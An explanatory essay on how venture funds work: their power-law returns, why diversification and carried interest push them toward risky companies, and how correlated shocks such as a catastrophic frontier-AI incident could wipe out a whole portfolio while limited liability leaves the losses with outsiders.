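# Venture capital's power-law logic and the risk of human extinction from AI

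## How does a venture fund work, and how unequal are its returns?

Venture capital is money that investors put into young private companies in exchange for shares. Most of those companies fail. Investors accept this because a few enormous successes have tended to pay for the rest, and because they can lose no more than they put into each company. Some of these investors now back frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. In May 2023 the chief executives of both, along with the head of Google DeepMind, signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, which said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Investors who rely on their losses being limited are therefore funding a technology that its makers say could cause human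 extinction.

### Where the money comes from and how it gets out

Venture capitalists usually invest through a venture fund, a limited partnership planned to last about ten years. NVCA's *2026 Yearbook* (2026), from the trade association of American venture investors, describes a division of labour that has barely changed in decades. Limited partners supply the money and have no say in day-to-day decisions. Most are institutions: pension funds, university endowments, sovereign wealth funds, and family offices, which each manage one rich family's fortune. The venture capitalists, as fund managers, choose the companies, often sit on their boards, and work towards a sale.

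American pension funds were late to invest in venture capital. Until 1979, their managers had reason to fear that a single reckless-looking investment could get them into legal trouble, however sound the rest of the portfolio was. That year the Department of Labor clarified that they could weigh risk across the whole portfolio. Venture fundraising tripled within five years.

A limited partner pays its commitment in installments, which the managers call for as they find companies to back. If it promised $10 million, it might receive a call for $500,000 in one quarter and $1.2 million two quarters later. Most calls come in the first three to five years, and a partner that fails to pay can forfeit the stake it already has. For roughly the first four years, the fund will look like a bad investment, because the managers are drawing fees and writing off early failures before the winners have had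 time to grow. NVCA warns newcomers to expect this even from a fund that eventually triples their money.

The managers' pay has two parts, known in the trade as "2 and 20". They charge an annual fee of about 2 percent of the money promised to the fund, regardless of results, so a $1 billion fund yields them $20 million a year. They also take carried interest, commonly 20 percent of the profit, once the limited partners have recovered their capital and earned a minimum return, typically 8 percent a year. In NVCA's worked example, limited partners put in $100 million and the fund returns $300 million. The managers receive about $40 million, which is 20 percent of the whole $200 million profit, and the limited partners receive the remaining $260 million of the fund's returns. The managers would receive less if the fund paid carried interest only on profit above the 8 percent hurdle. If the fund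 had returned nothing, the managers would have kept their fees but earned no carried interest, and the limited partners would have borne the loss, apart from any money the managers had invested themselves.

A fund gets cash back only when it sells its shares, which investors call an exit. The company may list on a stock exchange through an initial public offering (IPO), another company may buy it, or the fund may sell its stake privately to another investor. Acquisitions are far more common than listings, but listings are larger. In 2025 NVCA counted 1,396 acquisitions and 49 IPOs, with almost the same total disclosed value, $109.0 billion and $105.2 billion. The acquisition total is incomplete because fewer than one acquirer in seven published a price. Private sales of existing shares came to roughly another $106 billion.

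All this takes longer than the ten years a fund is designed to last. The median company that went public in 2025 did so a record 7.85 years after its first venture funding, and a fund may not make its first investment in a company until the fund's third or fourth year. Adam Grosher of the J. Paul Getty Trust, a limited partner, spoke of holding funds that are "15, 18, even 20 years old". The *US PE/VC Benchmark Commentary* from Cambridge Associates, an investment adviser that keeps records on thousands of funds, reports that American venture managers called $61 billion from limited partners in 2025 and returned $42 billion, some of it from funds begun in 2007. The backlog of companies waiting to go public or be sold is still growing. NVCA counted only 18 IPOs in the third quarter of 2026, while 992 unicorns, private companies valued at $1 billion or more, were worth a combined $5.7 trillion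 on paper. A limited partner that turns against one of its fund's companies in the third year can't order a sale and can't easily leave the fund.

### The vocabulary of risk

Venture investors measure success by the return multiple, the money returned divided by the money invested. A total loss is 0x, and a company that returns only the original investment is 1x. The venture firm Sequoia Capital invested $12.5 million in Google in 1999, and its stake was worth over $4 billion when it sold in 2005, a multiple of 320x, according to *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation* (Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2014).

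Expected value is the average of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Kerr and colleagues give the example of a project that costs $110 and has a 1 percent chance of being worth $10,000, and otherwise is worth nothing. Its expected value is

0.01 × $10,000 − $110 = −$10,

so nobody should fund it. Now suppose that a small trial can be run first. The trial goes well one time in ten, and after a good result the chance of success rises to 10 percent. The project is then worth 0.10 × $10,000 − $110 = $890, and since a good result has a one-in-ten chance, it makes sense to pay up to $89 for the trial. The overall odds of success are still 1 percent. What has changed is that the investor can stop after bad news without having spent the $110. This is why managers pay out money in rounds, a little at first and much more to the companies that seem to be working. Outside the textbook,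 of course, nobody knows that the chance is 1 percent, and the paper is emphatic that start-up investors face odds they cannot calculate.

Variance measures how widely outcomes scatter around their expected value, by averaging their squared distances from it. A guaranteed payment of $100 has a variance of zero. A 1 percent chance of $10,000 has the same expected value, $100, but a variance of 990,000, which corresponds to a standard deviation (a typical distance from the expected value) of about $995.

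How much that scatter matters to a fund depends on whether its holdings go wrong separately or together. Firm-specific risk affects one company, as when a failed drug trial ruins a biotech start-up, and it averages out across many holdings. If a fund holds a hundred of those 1 percent chances and they are independent, the typical swing in the average payoff per holding falls from $995 to about $100, because independent scatter shrinks with the square root of the number of holdings. Systematic risk affects many or all holdings at once, so adding more of them does not remove it. NVCA reports that when interest rates rose after the boom of 2021, the value of American venture deals fell by 53 percent and the IPO market effectively closed to good and bad companies alike.

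Limited liability caps a fund's loss on each company, because shareholders can lose no more than they invested. Suppose a fund has put $10 million into a chemical company and a leak does $1 billion of damage. The victims can ordinarily pursue the company for everything it owns, but the fund loses only its $10 million and owes them nothing.

Extinction risk is the probability that an event kills all humans. A 1 percent extinction risk from asteroids this century would mean a one in a hundred chance that an impact kills everyone by 2100.

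### A few companies make most of the money

Venture returns roughly follow a power law, a distribution so unequal that a few outcomes make up much of the total. Adult heights, by contrast, cluster around an average, and no one is ten times as tall as anyone else. In the strict mathematical sense, a power law means that, for large x, the share of investments returning more than x times the money invested falls in proportion to x^(−α), where α is a constant. If α were 1, companies that return over 100x would be a tenth as common as companies that return over 10x. Under a bell curve, there would be practically none. The smaller α is, the more the largest outcomes dominate. People in the industry mostly use the term loosely, and the evidence below supports the loose sense better than the strict one, because it sorts returns into a few broad bands that other very lopsided distributions would fit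 as well.

The most careful public figures are still those of Kerr and colleagues. Using a commercial database, they took American start-ups that received their first early-stage venture round between 1985 and 2009 and divided each company's value at exit by the total venture investment in it. About 55 percent ended at a loss. Only 6 percent returned more than five times the money invested, and that 6 percent produced about half of the gross return, which is all the money that came back before subtracting the amount invested. If those companies had also failed, a portfolio that doubled its investors' money would only have broken even.

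The database recorded no exit value for many acquisitions, bankruptcies and inactive companies, so Kerr and colleagues had to estimate those values. They assumed that buyers in unreported acquisitions paid 1.5 times what investors had put in, and that companies still listed as private but with no new financing for three years were worth a quarter of the amount invested. Both estimates are probably too high, because the researchers' own checks suggested that most of the unreported acquisitions were fire sales and most of the inactive companies were bankrupt. Overestimating the value of these poor investments makes returns look more equal than they were. The result also held under a wide range of other assumptions, including an implausible average of twice the money invested.

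William Sahlman, also of Harvard Business School, had found similar numbers in 2010 in the records of eleven early-stage venture firms. In that sample, 64 percent of investments lost money, and the 8 percent that returned more than five times the money invested generated about 60 percent of the gross return. The sample is small, and some of the companies may well appear in the national database too, so this is a useful but not fully independent check.

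Kerr and colleagues tested whether experienced managers can tell in advance the 6 percent of investments that become big winners from the 55 percent that lose money. A large, successful venture firm, which had invested more than $1 billion over a decade, gave them the scores its partners had assigned to each company when the firm first invested. About 60 percent of the firm's investments had ended at a loss. The correlation between score and eventual return multiple was 0.1, so the scores accounted for about 1 percent of the variation in returns. The scores of the big winners were statistically indistinguishable from those of the failures.

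The comparison covers only one firm, and only the companies its partners chose to fund. The partners may have been good at rejecting hopeless applicants, which the test could not measure, but they could hardly rank the companies they funded. Other professionals have missed winners altogether. David Cowan of Bessemer Venture Partners reportedly refused even to go near the garage where Google's founders were working. The practical answer is to hold many companies at once and, because of the shape of the payoff, to favor risky ones.

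More recent figures show a similar pattern but differ on the details. Stanford (2025), in *AI, Megadeals, and the Making of a Concentrated Venture Market*, an analysis for the data company PitchBook, reports that about 80 percent of venture investments return between 0x and 1x their cost and fewer than 5 percent return 20x or more. That is a much larger share of losses than in the older data. Part of the difference may arise because the 0x to 1x band includes investments that exactly returned their cost, but the note does not describe the sample behind its percentages. *Chasing Outliers*, written for financial advisers by iCapital, a company that sells access to private funds, cites an analysis by the private-markets investment firm StepStone of 126,000 deals made between 2000 and 2024. Almost half returned less than their cost, while about 3 percent produced nearly half of total returns.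 StepStone's figures are closer to the academic results, and its sample is known to be large.

Because returns are unequal among companies, they are also unequal among funds. Carta, which provides software to start-ups and funds, reports in *Q4 2025 VC Fund Performance* that the median fund begun in 2019 stood at 1.33x at the end of 2025, counting unsold shares at their estimated value. The 75th-percentile fund stood at 1.9x and the 90th-percentile fund at 3.01x. NVCA itself says that average venture returns roughly equal those of public stock indices, and that a minority of funds accounts for whatever premium there is. A limited partner that wants to beat the stock market therefore needs to invest in one of those funds, which in turn needs to have backed one of the few companies with very large returns.

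SpaceX, which had absorbed the AI company xAI, went public in June 2026 at about $1.7 trillion. According to PitchBook and NVCA's *PitchBook-NVCA Venture Monitor* (2026), that was 17 times the size of the largest earlier listing by an American venture-backed technology company. Anthropic and OpenAI had by then filed confidentially for IPOs, and PitchBook and NVCA expected the three listings together to generate more value than all American venture-backed exits since 2000. Commonfund, which invests for endowments, calculates that the top 1 percent of exits made up 17 percent of exit value in 2005 to 2010 and about 80 percent since 2023, or 45 percent without SpaceX, as reported in *Where Wall Street is Meeting Venture*, a newsletter from Fifth Era, which sells AI venture investments. Exit value differs from return, however, because an investor who bought into SpaceX a year before the listing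 earned a lower multiple than its earliest backers.

Concentration at the top may not be new. According to PitchBook's *2025 Annual US VC Valuations and Returns Report*, the ten largest American unicorns accounted for 51.8 percent of the value of all American unicorns in 2025, up from 18.5 percent in 2022 but slightly below the 2016 share of 53.1 percent.

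## Why does a diversified fund prefer riskier companies?

Two mechanisms push a venture fund towards risky companies. Diversification lets an investor tolerate firm-specific variance, because the ups and downs of separate companies average out. A convex payoff, which gains more from good outcomes than it loses from bad ones, makes an investor want variance. If two companies have the same expected value, a perfectly diversified investor doesn't care which one it gets, but an investor with a convex payoff picks the riskier one. That investor may pick the riskier company even when its expected value is lower.

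### Thirty long shots

Suppose one company has a 60 percent chance of doubling its investors' money and otherwise returns nothing. Its expected return is 1.2x. A riskier company has a 5 percent chance of returning 50x and otherwise returns nothing, so its expected return is 2.5x. Few people would put their life savings into the riskier company, because they would have a 95 percent chance of losing everything.

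Economists represent this reluctance with a utility function, a formula for how much satisfaction a sum of money brings. In a simple version, satisfaction grows with the square root of wealth, so four times the money brings only twice the satisfaction. For someone with everything in the risky company, expected utility is 0.05 × √50, or about 0.35, which is roughly what a guaranteed 0.13x would give. By the same calculation, the safe company is worth a guaranteed 0.72x, so a cautious person chooses it.

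Now suppose the same cautious person splits the money equally among thirty companies of one kind, which we assume succeed or fail independently.

| Portfolio | Expected return | Chance of losing money | Equally attractive guaranteed return |
|---|---|---|---|
| One safe company | 1.2x | 40% | 0.72x |
| One risky company | 2.5x | 95% | 0.13x |
| Thirty safe companies | 1.2x | 10% | 1.19x |
| Thirty risky companies | 2.5x | 21% | 1.84x |

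Each failure now costs a thirtieth of the fund, and a single winner returns 50/30, or about 1.67, times the fund. The chance of at least one winner is 1 − 0.95³⁰, about 79 percent. The risky portfolio is now the better choice, even though the investor is as cautious as before.

A diversified fund prefers the risky companies only because they have a higher expected value. If their chance of success were 2.4 percent, their expected return would be 1.2x, the same as that of the safe companies. A fund with many thousands of them would then do about as well as one with many thousands of safe companies, and a fund with thirty would still lose everything 48 percent of the time. Diversification removes a reason to turn down a risky company that is worth more on average, but it doesn't make risk attractive in itself.

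Some evidence suggests that riskier start-ups earn investors more on average. In *The Price of Diversifiable Risk*, Ewens, Jones and Rhodes-Kropf argue that firm-specific risk should affect the price of venture deals, even though limited partners can diversify it away, because of the three-way relationship between limited partners, managers and founders. *Risk-Seeking Governance* (Broughman and Wansley, 2023) cites the published study's finding that the quarter of funds with the most firm-specific risk beat the predictions of standard pricing models by 2.55 percent every three months, while the quarter with the least fell short by 1.6 percent. Some of that gap may be hindsight, since one enormous winner makes a fund look both volatile and successful.

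*Diversification, risk, and returns in venture capital* (Buchner, Mohamed and Schwienbacher, 2017) tested whether more diversified funds choose riskier companies, using an international sample of funds. More diversified funds tend to perform better, and the results supported riskier choices as an explanation, though the study allows that other causes may also contribute.

Zoabi (2025) argues that spreading money across more companies can increase risk if a company's chance of success depends on how much money it gets. Suppose $10 million buys one project a 50 percent chance of paying $30 million, while $5 million buys each of two projects a 25 percent chance of the same payoff. The expected payoff is $15 million either way, but splitting the money raises the chance of getting nothing from 50 percent to 56 percent and increases the variance by half. On this view, cautious managers might hold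 fewer companies, and the higher returns of diversified funds could be a reward for the extra risk. The thirty-company example avoids the problem by assuming that a thirtieth of the fund is enough for each company, which is plausible for a software start-up but much less so for a company that must build a factory.

### Why averaging works slowly

The thirty companies had only two possible outcomes. Real returns vary far more, and the Pareto distribution is the standard mathematical model of a power law. If m is the smallest return that the model covers, the probability that an investment returns more than x is

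P(X > x) = (m/x)^α, for x ≥ m.

The mean is αm/(α − 1) when α is greater than 1, and infinite otherwise. The variance is αm²/[(α − 1)²(α − 2)] when α is greater than 2, and infinite when α is between 1 and 2.

These limits arise because larger returns are also rarer. A return ten times larger is 10^α times rarer. If α is above 1, each successive tenfold band of returns adds less to the average than the one before, and the average is finite. If α is 1 or less, these contributions never shrink and their sum has no limit. Variance depends on squared returns, which grow a hundredfold at each step, so it is finite only if α exceeds 2.

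Othman (2020), in *What AngelList Data Says About Power-Law Returns In Venture Capital*, used data on 1,808 early-stage investments made through AngelList, a platform on which investors back start-ups, and estimated an α of about 1.3 for the investments that made money. (The paper gives 2.3, the exponent in the usual formula for a power law's density, which is one higher than the α used here.) At this value of α, the distribution has a finite mean but infinite variance.

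With α at 1.3 and m at 1x, the average return on a successful investment is 4.3x. About half of that average comes from returns below 10x, a quarter from returns between 10x and 100x, and a quarter from returns above 100x, which only one success in 400 achieves. A fund with thirty successful companies has about a 7 percent chance of owning one of these, so most funds miss the quarter of the expected return that comes from them. Ordinarily an investor can halve the spread of the average return by holding four times as many companies, but at an α of 1.3 it takes about twenty times as many.

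*Power Laws in Venture*, a 2015 Reaction Wheel blog post, explains how such a distribution might arise. Suppose every company's value grows at a steady rate g, and exits occur at random after an average of i years. A company returns more than x times the investment only if it is held for longer than (ln x)/g years, which happens with probability x^(−1/(gi)). This is a Pareto distribution with α = 1/(gi). With a continuously compounded growth rate of 26 percent and an average holding period of four years, α is 0.96, slightly below the threshold of 1 at which the mean becomes infinite. Faster growth or a longer average holding period makes the tail heavier.

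The post's estimates from venture data run from about 0.7 to 1.3 on the same scale, and the author derived several of them from thin summary charts, so they are too rough to show whether the true figure is above or below 1. An infinite mean also can't be literally true, because no company can be worth more than the whole economy. Othman's evidence on the shape of the tail is better. The main alternative, a lognormal distribution, arises when a company's value changes by a random percentage each day. It fitted the AngelList data well up to about 10x but made the platform's best return, over 100x, virtually impossible. However, many of the AngelList returns were estimates for companies that had not yet been sold.

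### Back every company, or only a few?

If a small fund will probably miss the companies that produce most of the returns, one response is to invest in every company. Othman (2019), in *Startup Growth and Venture Returns*, recommended investing in every credible deal at the seed stage, a start-up's first substantial round of funding. In ten-year simulations, fewer than 10 percent of investors beat an index of all the deals, even if they had some skill at choosing.

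In Kauffman Fellows' *Venture Returns with Abe Othman of AngelList*, Othman said that making more random investments raises the expected return under a power law with an unbounded mean, but leaves it unchanged under almost any other distribution. Strictly speaking, an infinite expected return stays infinite however many companies an investor holds, but the return a typical investor will actually see rises. The effect also depends on the stage, because an investor who misses the best deal in a late round might forgo a 5x return, while the return missed at the seed stage has no comparable limit.

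The 2020 study tested the idea by drawing ten-company portfolios at random from the 1,808 investments. Before fees, the index beat 66 percent of them. With fees applied to both the index and the portfolios, it beat 74 percent, so Othman concluded that only a top-quartile fund outperforms the early-stage market. The best of 50,000 simulated portfolios typically returned about 19x.

The 66 percent is easy to misread because, before fees, random portfolios have the same average return as the index by construction. The index beats most of them because a few portfolios with giant winners pull the average well above the median. A pension fund that spread its money over many ten-company funds would therefore lose little from their concentration, apart from the fees. The simulated managers also had no skill, so the test couldn't show whether real managers have any.

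Peter Thiel, who turned $500,000 of early Facebook shares into about $1.1 billion, draws the opposite conclusion from the same power law. He advises investors to choose seven or eight companies that could each return at least 10x. He thinks anyone who buys a hundred for safety is probably thinking sloppily, because there aren't a hundred businesses that deserve that much conviction. Dave McClure, another start-up investor, disagrees. He argues that if a company has a 1 or 2 percent chance of reaching a billion-dollar valuation, a fund needs at least 50 to 100 companies for a reasonable chance of owning one. With 100 companies at 1 percent or 50 at 2 percent, that chance is still only about 63 percent. A fund of eight would have at most a 15 percent chance, unless its managers could pick companies with better odds.

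Thiel's advice therefore depends on investors being able to predict which companies will succeed, and the evidence that they can is poor. Besides the venture firm whose scores barely predicted its returns, Kerr and colleagues cite a study of angel investors, who put their own money into young companies. Their initial interest in the deals they funded had a correlation below 0.1 with the deals' eventual success. Thiel's worry about supply is harder to dismiss. According to Reaction Wheel, small American businesses grow by about 7.5 percent a year on average, while venture investors look for about 30 percent. Buying more companies helps only if the extra ones could also grow that fast. AngelList has since published a post by Othman titled *The Impossibility of "Indexing" Seed* (September 2026), so Othman may no longer hold the view behind the 2019 recommendation.

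Neither side recommends safe companies. Thiel wants every company in the fund to be capable of enormous growth, and an index of seed deals succeeds only if some of its companies are.

### Paying in stages

Most managers avoid choosing between the two by investing in rounds, backing many companies at first and concentrating on a few later. Each round typically funds a start-up for 12 to 24 months. Kerr and colleagues describe a venture firm as running "a portfolio of tests". A venture firm usually has to invest early to secure a large share of the winner, whereas a stock-market fund can buy a company's shares years later.

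Staging also introduces the second mechanism, because the right to stop gives the investor a convex payoff. For Kerr and colleagues' $110 project, with its 1 percent chance of being worth $10,000, the early test was worth up to $89. A test is worth more when its possible results are further apart. If it could only show that the chance of success was either 0.5 percent or 1.5 percent, with equal probability, the investor would stop after the worse result and go ahead after the better one, expecting to gain $40. That test would be worth $20. A perfect test, which identified the one project in a hundred that works, would be worth $98.90. The overall chance of success is 1 percent in each case, but the investor gains from greater uncertainty because it can invest after a good result and stop after a bad one.

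This works only where an early test is cheap compared with the full project. A software company can learn a lot from a few thousand users. A company with a new way to produce renewable energy may have to build a large plant before anyone knows whether the process is profitable. Venture investors invested heavily in biofuels and solar technology before they learned this, and according to Kerr and colleagues, they have largely avoided such companies since.

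### Carried interest as an option

Carried interest is another convex payoff, because managers share in a fund's profit but not in its losses. For a $300 million fund that ends up worth V million dollars, and ignoring the limited partners' minimum return, the managers get

0.2 × max(V − 300, 0).

A call option, the right to buy something later at a fixed price, has the same kind of payoff. Its holder gains when the market price rises above the fixed price but loses nothing more when it falls further below. The table compares three ways of running the fund, in millions of dollars before management fees.

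| Outcome of the fund | Average value | Managers' average carried interest | Limited partners' average share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain 1.1x | 330 | 6 | 324 |
| Even chance of 0.2x or 2.0x | 330 | 30 | 300 |
| Even chance of 0x or 1.5x | 225 | 15 | 210 |

The first two cases have the same average value, but the managers earn five times as much on average from the gamble, receiving $60 million if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. The extra $24 million comes out of the limited partners' average share. In the last case, the gamble loses a quarter of the fund's value on average. Managers who cared only about carried interest would still prefer it to the certain 1.1x, a preference that no amount of diversification could produce.

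The incentive to take risks is strongest when a fund is near or below breaking even. If a fund is sure to return between 2x and 4x, the managers' share changes by a fifth of every dollar gained or lost, so a wider spread around 3x doesn't raise their pay on average. Managers also have reasons for caution, since they usually have some of their own money in the fund, and a manager who returns 0.2x will struggle to raise another fund and earn another ten years of fees.

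In one lawsuit involving this incentive, shareholders of Good Technology, a software company, claimed that venture investors on its board had rejected a stock-market listing because it wouldn't have returned enough for the investors to collect carried interest. The company stayed private and pursued a better deal, which never came. Broughman and Wansley use the case to illustrate the problem, but the shareholders' claims are allegations, and one case can't show how often such things happen.

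### Persuading the founders

Fund managers can choose risky companies, but founders run them, and most of a founder's wealth and working life is tied up in a single company. By the arithmetic in the first table, a sensible founder should prefer the safe option that the fund rejects.

For thirty years, most scholars worried that founders would take too much risk, and they saw investors as a restraint. William Sahlman set out this view in 1990 and others developed it into what Broughman and Wansley call the monitor model. In this model, founders know more about their companies than investors do and may waste the investors' money or gamble with it. Investors protect themselves by paying founders in shares, releasing money in stages, and taking board seats from which they can replace a bad chief executive. They also buy preferred stock, which carries a liquidation preference, the right to get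 their investment back before the founders receive anything.

Investors have been doing less of this. Broughman and Wansley collect the evidence:

- Between 2002 and 2017, the share of start-up boards that venture investors controlled after the first major round fell from 37.3 percent to 10.1 percent.
- A study from the mid-1990s found that 40 percent of founding chief executives lost the job within forty months. Among companies first funded between 2004 and 2014, about 15 percent had replaced the founder within four years.
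- In venture-backed listings, shares that give founders extra votes went from under 10 percent of cases in the 1990s and 2000s to around 30 percent.

The usual explanation is that investors had too much money and too few good companies, so they competed for founders by no longer asking for control. Josh Lerner and Ramana Nanda pointed out that if monitoring makes companies more valuable, an investor who monitors could offer founders a higher price instead of giving up control. Broughman and Wansley answer that a higher price leaves the founder with more shares in the same risky company, and a nervous founder may prefer less risk to more shares. So investors compete by offering founders protection, and the founders pursue bolder strategies in return.

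In their model of how the bargain could work, a start-up needs $20 million over two rounds. A cautious strategy leaves it worth $12 million, $20 million, $25 million or $75 million, with equal probability, for an average of $33 million. A bold strategy leaves it worth nothing half the time and otherwise $50 million or $150 million, for an average of $50 million. The founder has the square-root utility function from the earlier example and chooses the cautious strategy if everyone holds ordinary shares.

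The liquidation preference leads the founder to choose the bold strategy over the cautious one. Investors take the first $20 million of any sale, and the founder shares in what remains. Under the cautious strategy, the remainder is zero, zero, $5 million or $55 million. Under the bold one, it is zero, zero, $30 million or $130 million. The preference makes the investors' own claim safer, but it also removes the modest payouts that made caution attractive to the founder.

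The bold strategy gives the founder $30 million on average, but the founder still dislikes the risk, and in the model the uncertainty costs the founder the equivalent of $17.25 million. If investors let the founder sell $2 million of shares at a fair price when the company is doing well at the second round, the average payout stays the same and the cost of the uncertainty falls to $14.79 million. The founder is nearly $2.5 million better off, and the investors give up nothing on average. An investor who monitored the company would raise its value slightly. The founder finds that investor's offer almost equal to a lenient investor's offer without the share sale, but clearly prefers the lenient investor when the sale is included.

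Broughman and Wansley chose numbers to make this a close call, and they say that other numbers would give other results. The bold strategy also has a higher average value. Diversified investors should want it for that reason, and the investors in the model do, without needing any taste for variance. Carried interest would give the managers a further reason to want it, and might lead them to push for strategies that are bolder but worth less on average.

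Early share sales of this kind are now common. A partner at a Silicon Valley law firm estimated in 2021 that half of early rounds included some cash for founders. Investors also offer job security. Founders Fund, Thiel's venture firm, has announced that it won't replace founders. When a company fails, its investors may arrange a soft landing by finding the founders new jobs or persuading a larger company to buy the start-up for its staff. Investors almost never sue. When the venture firm Benchmark went to court in 2017 to remove Travis Kalanick, Uber's founder, other founders said openly that they would hesitate to take its money.

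Investors give most of their advice in private, so it is harder to prove that they ask for boldness in return. Broughman and Wansley rely on investors' public statements and on strategies that many of the investors' companies share. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn and a partner at the venture firm Greylock, recommends "blitzscaling", which means growing very fast and leaving unsolved any problem that won't soon kill the company. Zenefits, an insurance start-up, planned to hire 20 salespeople by the end of 2014, and an investor on its board told its chief executive to aim for five times as many. The company let unlicensed people sell insurance, which is a felony in Washington state. Uber and Airbnb defied local rules until many governments changed them, and were worth about $76 billion and $101 billion on their first days as public companies. Aereo, which sold access to broadcast television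 online, tried something similar but lost in the Supreme Court in 2014 and went bankrupt within months.

These famous cases are a poor guide to how often investors push founders into danger. Competition for founders could explain much of the leniency without any bargain over risk. But the theory, unlike the monitor model, explains why venture investors can have so little interest in a decent, modest business. Trados, a translation-software company, made a record quarterly profit of $1.1 million at the end of 2004, and its chief executive asked for $4 million to expand. The investors on its board wanted to sell. One of them, from Sequoia, wrote to his partners that he was "not spending a lot of time on this investment". The company could sell for perhaps $60 million, of which $57.9 million would go to the investors under their liquidation preferences.

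In *On Indexing*, Tringas makes a related complaint about the AngelList data. Tringas, whose own fund looks for slower-growing companies, argues that when investors tell a start-up to hire fast and spend its seed money within 18 months, they make it more likely either to become enormous or to fail. If so, investors partly create the power law themselves, and the data show how start-ups perform under that advice but not how they would have performed under more careful advice.

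### People outside the bargain

Founders and investors can negotiate over the risk they share, but their strategies also create what economists call externalities, effects on people who have no part in the deal. Customers of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange backed by Sequoia and other venture firms, lost billions of dollars that the company had taken from their accounts. Its venture investors hadn't taken board seats, so they were in no position to notice. In *Risk-Seeking Corporate Governance*, a summary of their theory on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Broughman and Wansley warn that society may be left with "unbargained-for risks".

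Company law does little to limit this risk-taking. Courts in Delaware, whose law governs many American companies, generally leave business strategy to the directors. Shareholders have a realistic case mainly when a board sells the company on terms that favor some owners over others. Broughman and Wansley don't conclude that risk-taking is bad overall. People disagree about whether Uber's defiance of taxi rules served the public, and Broughman and Wansley note that society may lose a great deal when cautious people decide never to start a company.

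But a strategy can be good for a fund and bad overall. Suppose a fund owns all of a company worth $20 million. A new strategy has a 50% chance of adding $100 million to the company's value and a 50% chance of causing $400 million of damage to other people. Limited liability means that the fund can lose only its $20 million, so it gains $40 million on average. If the strategy fails, the victims recover the company's $20 million and bear the other $380 million, which makes their average loss $190 million. Diversification doesn't reduce that average. If the fund owns thirty such companies that succeed or fail independently, the totals become more predictable, with a gain of about $1.2 billion for the fund and a loss of about $5.7 billion for outsiders.

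## What happens when all the holdings can fail together?

The thirty long shots made a good portfolio because they succeeded or failed independently. Real companies also face systematic risk, which affects many of them at once. A fund bears more of this risk when its holdings are more correlated. The correlation between two holdings, written ρ, is 0 when their returns are unrelated and 1 when their returns move together perfectly.

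### The risk that diversification leaves

Suppose a fund puts equal amounts into n companies. Each company's return has variance σ², and every pair has the same correlation ρ. The fund's return is the average of the n returns. To find its variance, add up the n individual variances and the covariances, which measure how far two returns move together and here equal ρσ². Each company pairs with n − 1 others, so there are n(n − 1) covariances to add. Averaging divides every return by n, and so divides every term by n²:

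Variance of the fund = [nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²]/n² = σ²/n + (1 − 1/n)ρσ².

As n grows, the first term shrinks towards zero and the second approaches ρσ², so adding holdings can't reduce the variance below ρσ². If ρ is 0.25, a fund with ten companies has 32.5 percent of the variance of a single company, a fund with a hundred has 25.75 percent, and a fund with a million has about 25 percent.

### Thirty long shots and one shock

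Each of the thirty companies had a 5 percent chance of returning 50x and otherwise returned nothing. This version adds a 10 percent chance, over the life of the fund, of a shock that makes every holding worthless. If the shock doesn't come, the companies succeed or fail independently, as before. The last column shows what the portfolio is worth to the cautious person from the earlier example.

| Portfolio | Expected return | Chance of total loss | Equally attractive guaranteed return |
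|---|---|---|---|
| 30 companies, no shock | 2.5x | 21% | 1.84x |
| 300 companies, no shock | 2.5x | about 1 in 5 million | 2.46x |
| 30 companies, 10% chance of shock | 2.25x | 29% | 1.49x |
| 300 companies, 10% chance of shock | 2.25x | 10% | 1.99x |

With thirty companies, the chance of total loss is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.95³⁰, or about 29 percent. With 300, they almost certainly won't all fail separately, but the shock is just as likely, so the chance of losing everything falls only to about 10 percent.

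The shock can wipe out the whole fund, whereas no other single event could cost it more than a thirtieth of its money. Limited liability still means the fund owes nothing beyond what it loses. The bet still looks attractive because a 10 percent chance of ruin lowers the expected return by only a tenth. An investor who cared only about the average return would accept up to a 60 percent chance of a shock, at which point the expected return falls to 1x. Even the cautious person would accept a chance of about 26 percent with 30 companies and 36 percent with 300.

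The shock doesn't make safer companies more appealing either, if it would destroy them too. Thirty of the safe companies, each with a 60 percent chance of doubling the money, would now be worth the same to the cautious person as a guaranteed 0.97x, so they would do better to keep the cash. Only a large return can make up for a one-in-ten chance of losing everything.

An investor could easily overlook the one-in-ten chance that all the long shots fail together. The correlation between any two of them is only about 0.005, because nearly all of each company's variance comes from its own small chance of a 50x return. The floor, ρσ², corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.75x, which looks tolerable beside an expected return of 2.25x. Past returns might not reveal the risk either, because the companies would have looked completely independent in a decade without the shock.

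### How AI companies could fail together

A market crash, like the one that followed the boom of 2021, is the most obvious shock that could hit all the holdings at once. AI companies also have contracts that could spread a fall in demand from one to another. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that Anthropic disclosed $750 billion in computing commitments in the share prospectus it filed in October 2026. Some of the agreements require minimum payments whatever the demand, while Anthropic's own customers can cut their usage fairly quickly. Anthropic warned that failing to meet certain obligations could trigger defaults elsewhere, force it to repay debt early and cut off its access to computing power. Its suppliers would then lose revenue they had expected.

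Ortutay (2026) reports in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* that Anthropic gets much of its revenue from a small number of customers, including SpaceX and Microsoft. A fund that owns shares in both SpaceX and Anthropic therefore owns a supplier and one of its main customers, so it is less diversified than its number of holdings suggests.

An accident at one lab could instead hurt the others through the political reaction. Anthropic told investors that, even if its own models caused no harm, "a significant safety incident involving any frontier AI could trigger broad reputational damage". It said that public backlash and sweeping regulation might follow and hurt its business. If a fund holds shares in several frontier labs, an accident at the most careless one could therefore reduce the value of them all.

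Companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves against later lawsuits, so the warning isn't a forecast, and it includes no probability. An accident at one lab could even help its rivals if customers and regulators blamed it on that lab's carelessness, and expensive new rules might burden small competitors more than large ones. The 10 percent chance of total loss in the example is an illustration, and nobody has good data to estimate the real figure.

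Insurers rely on averaging, as venture funds do, and it fails for both when losses happen together. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning that even the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

### Should diversified shareholders restrain companies?

An investor may own both the company that causes a shock and the companies that suffer from it. *Systematic Stewardship* (Gordon, 2022) argues that the largest diversified investors should use their shareholder votes to reduce systematic risk. Its main candidates for this role are index funds, which hold nearly every listed company and charge very low fees.

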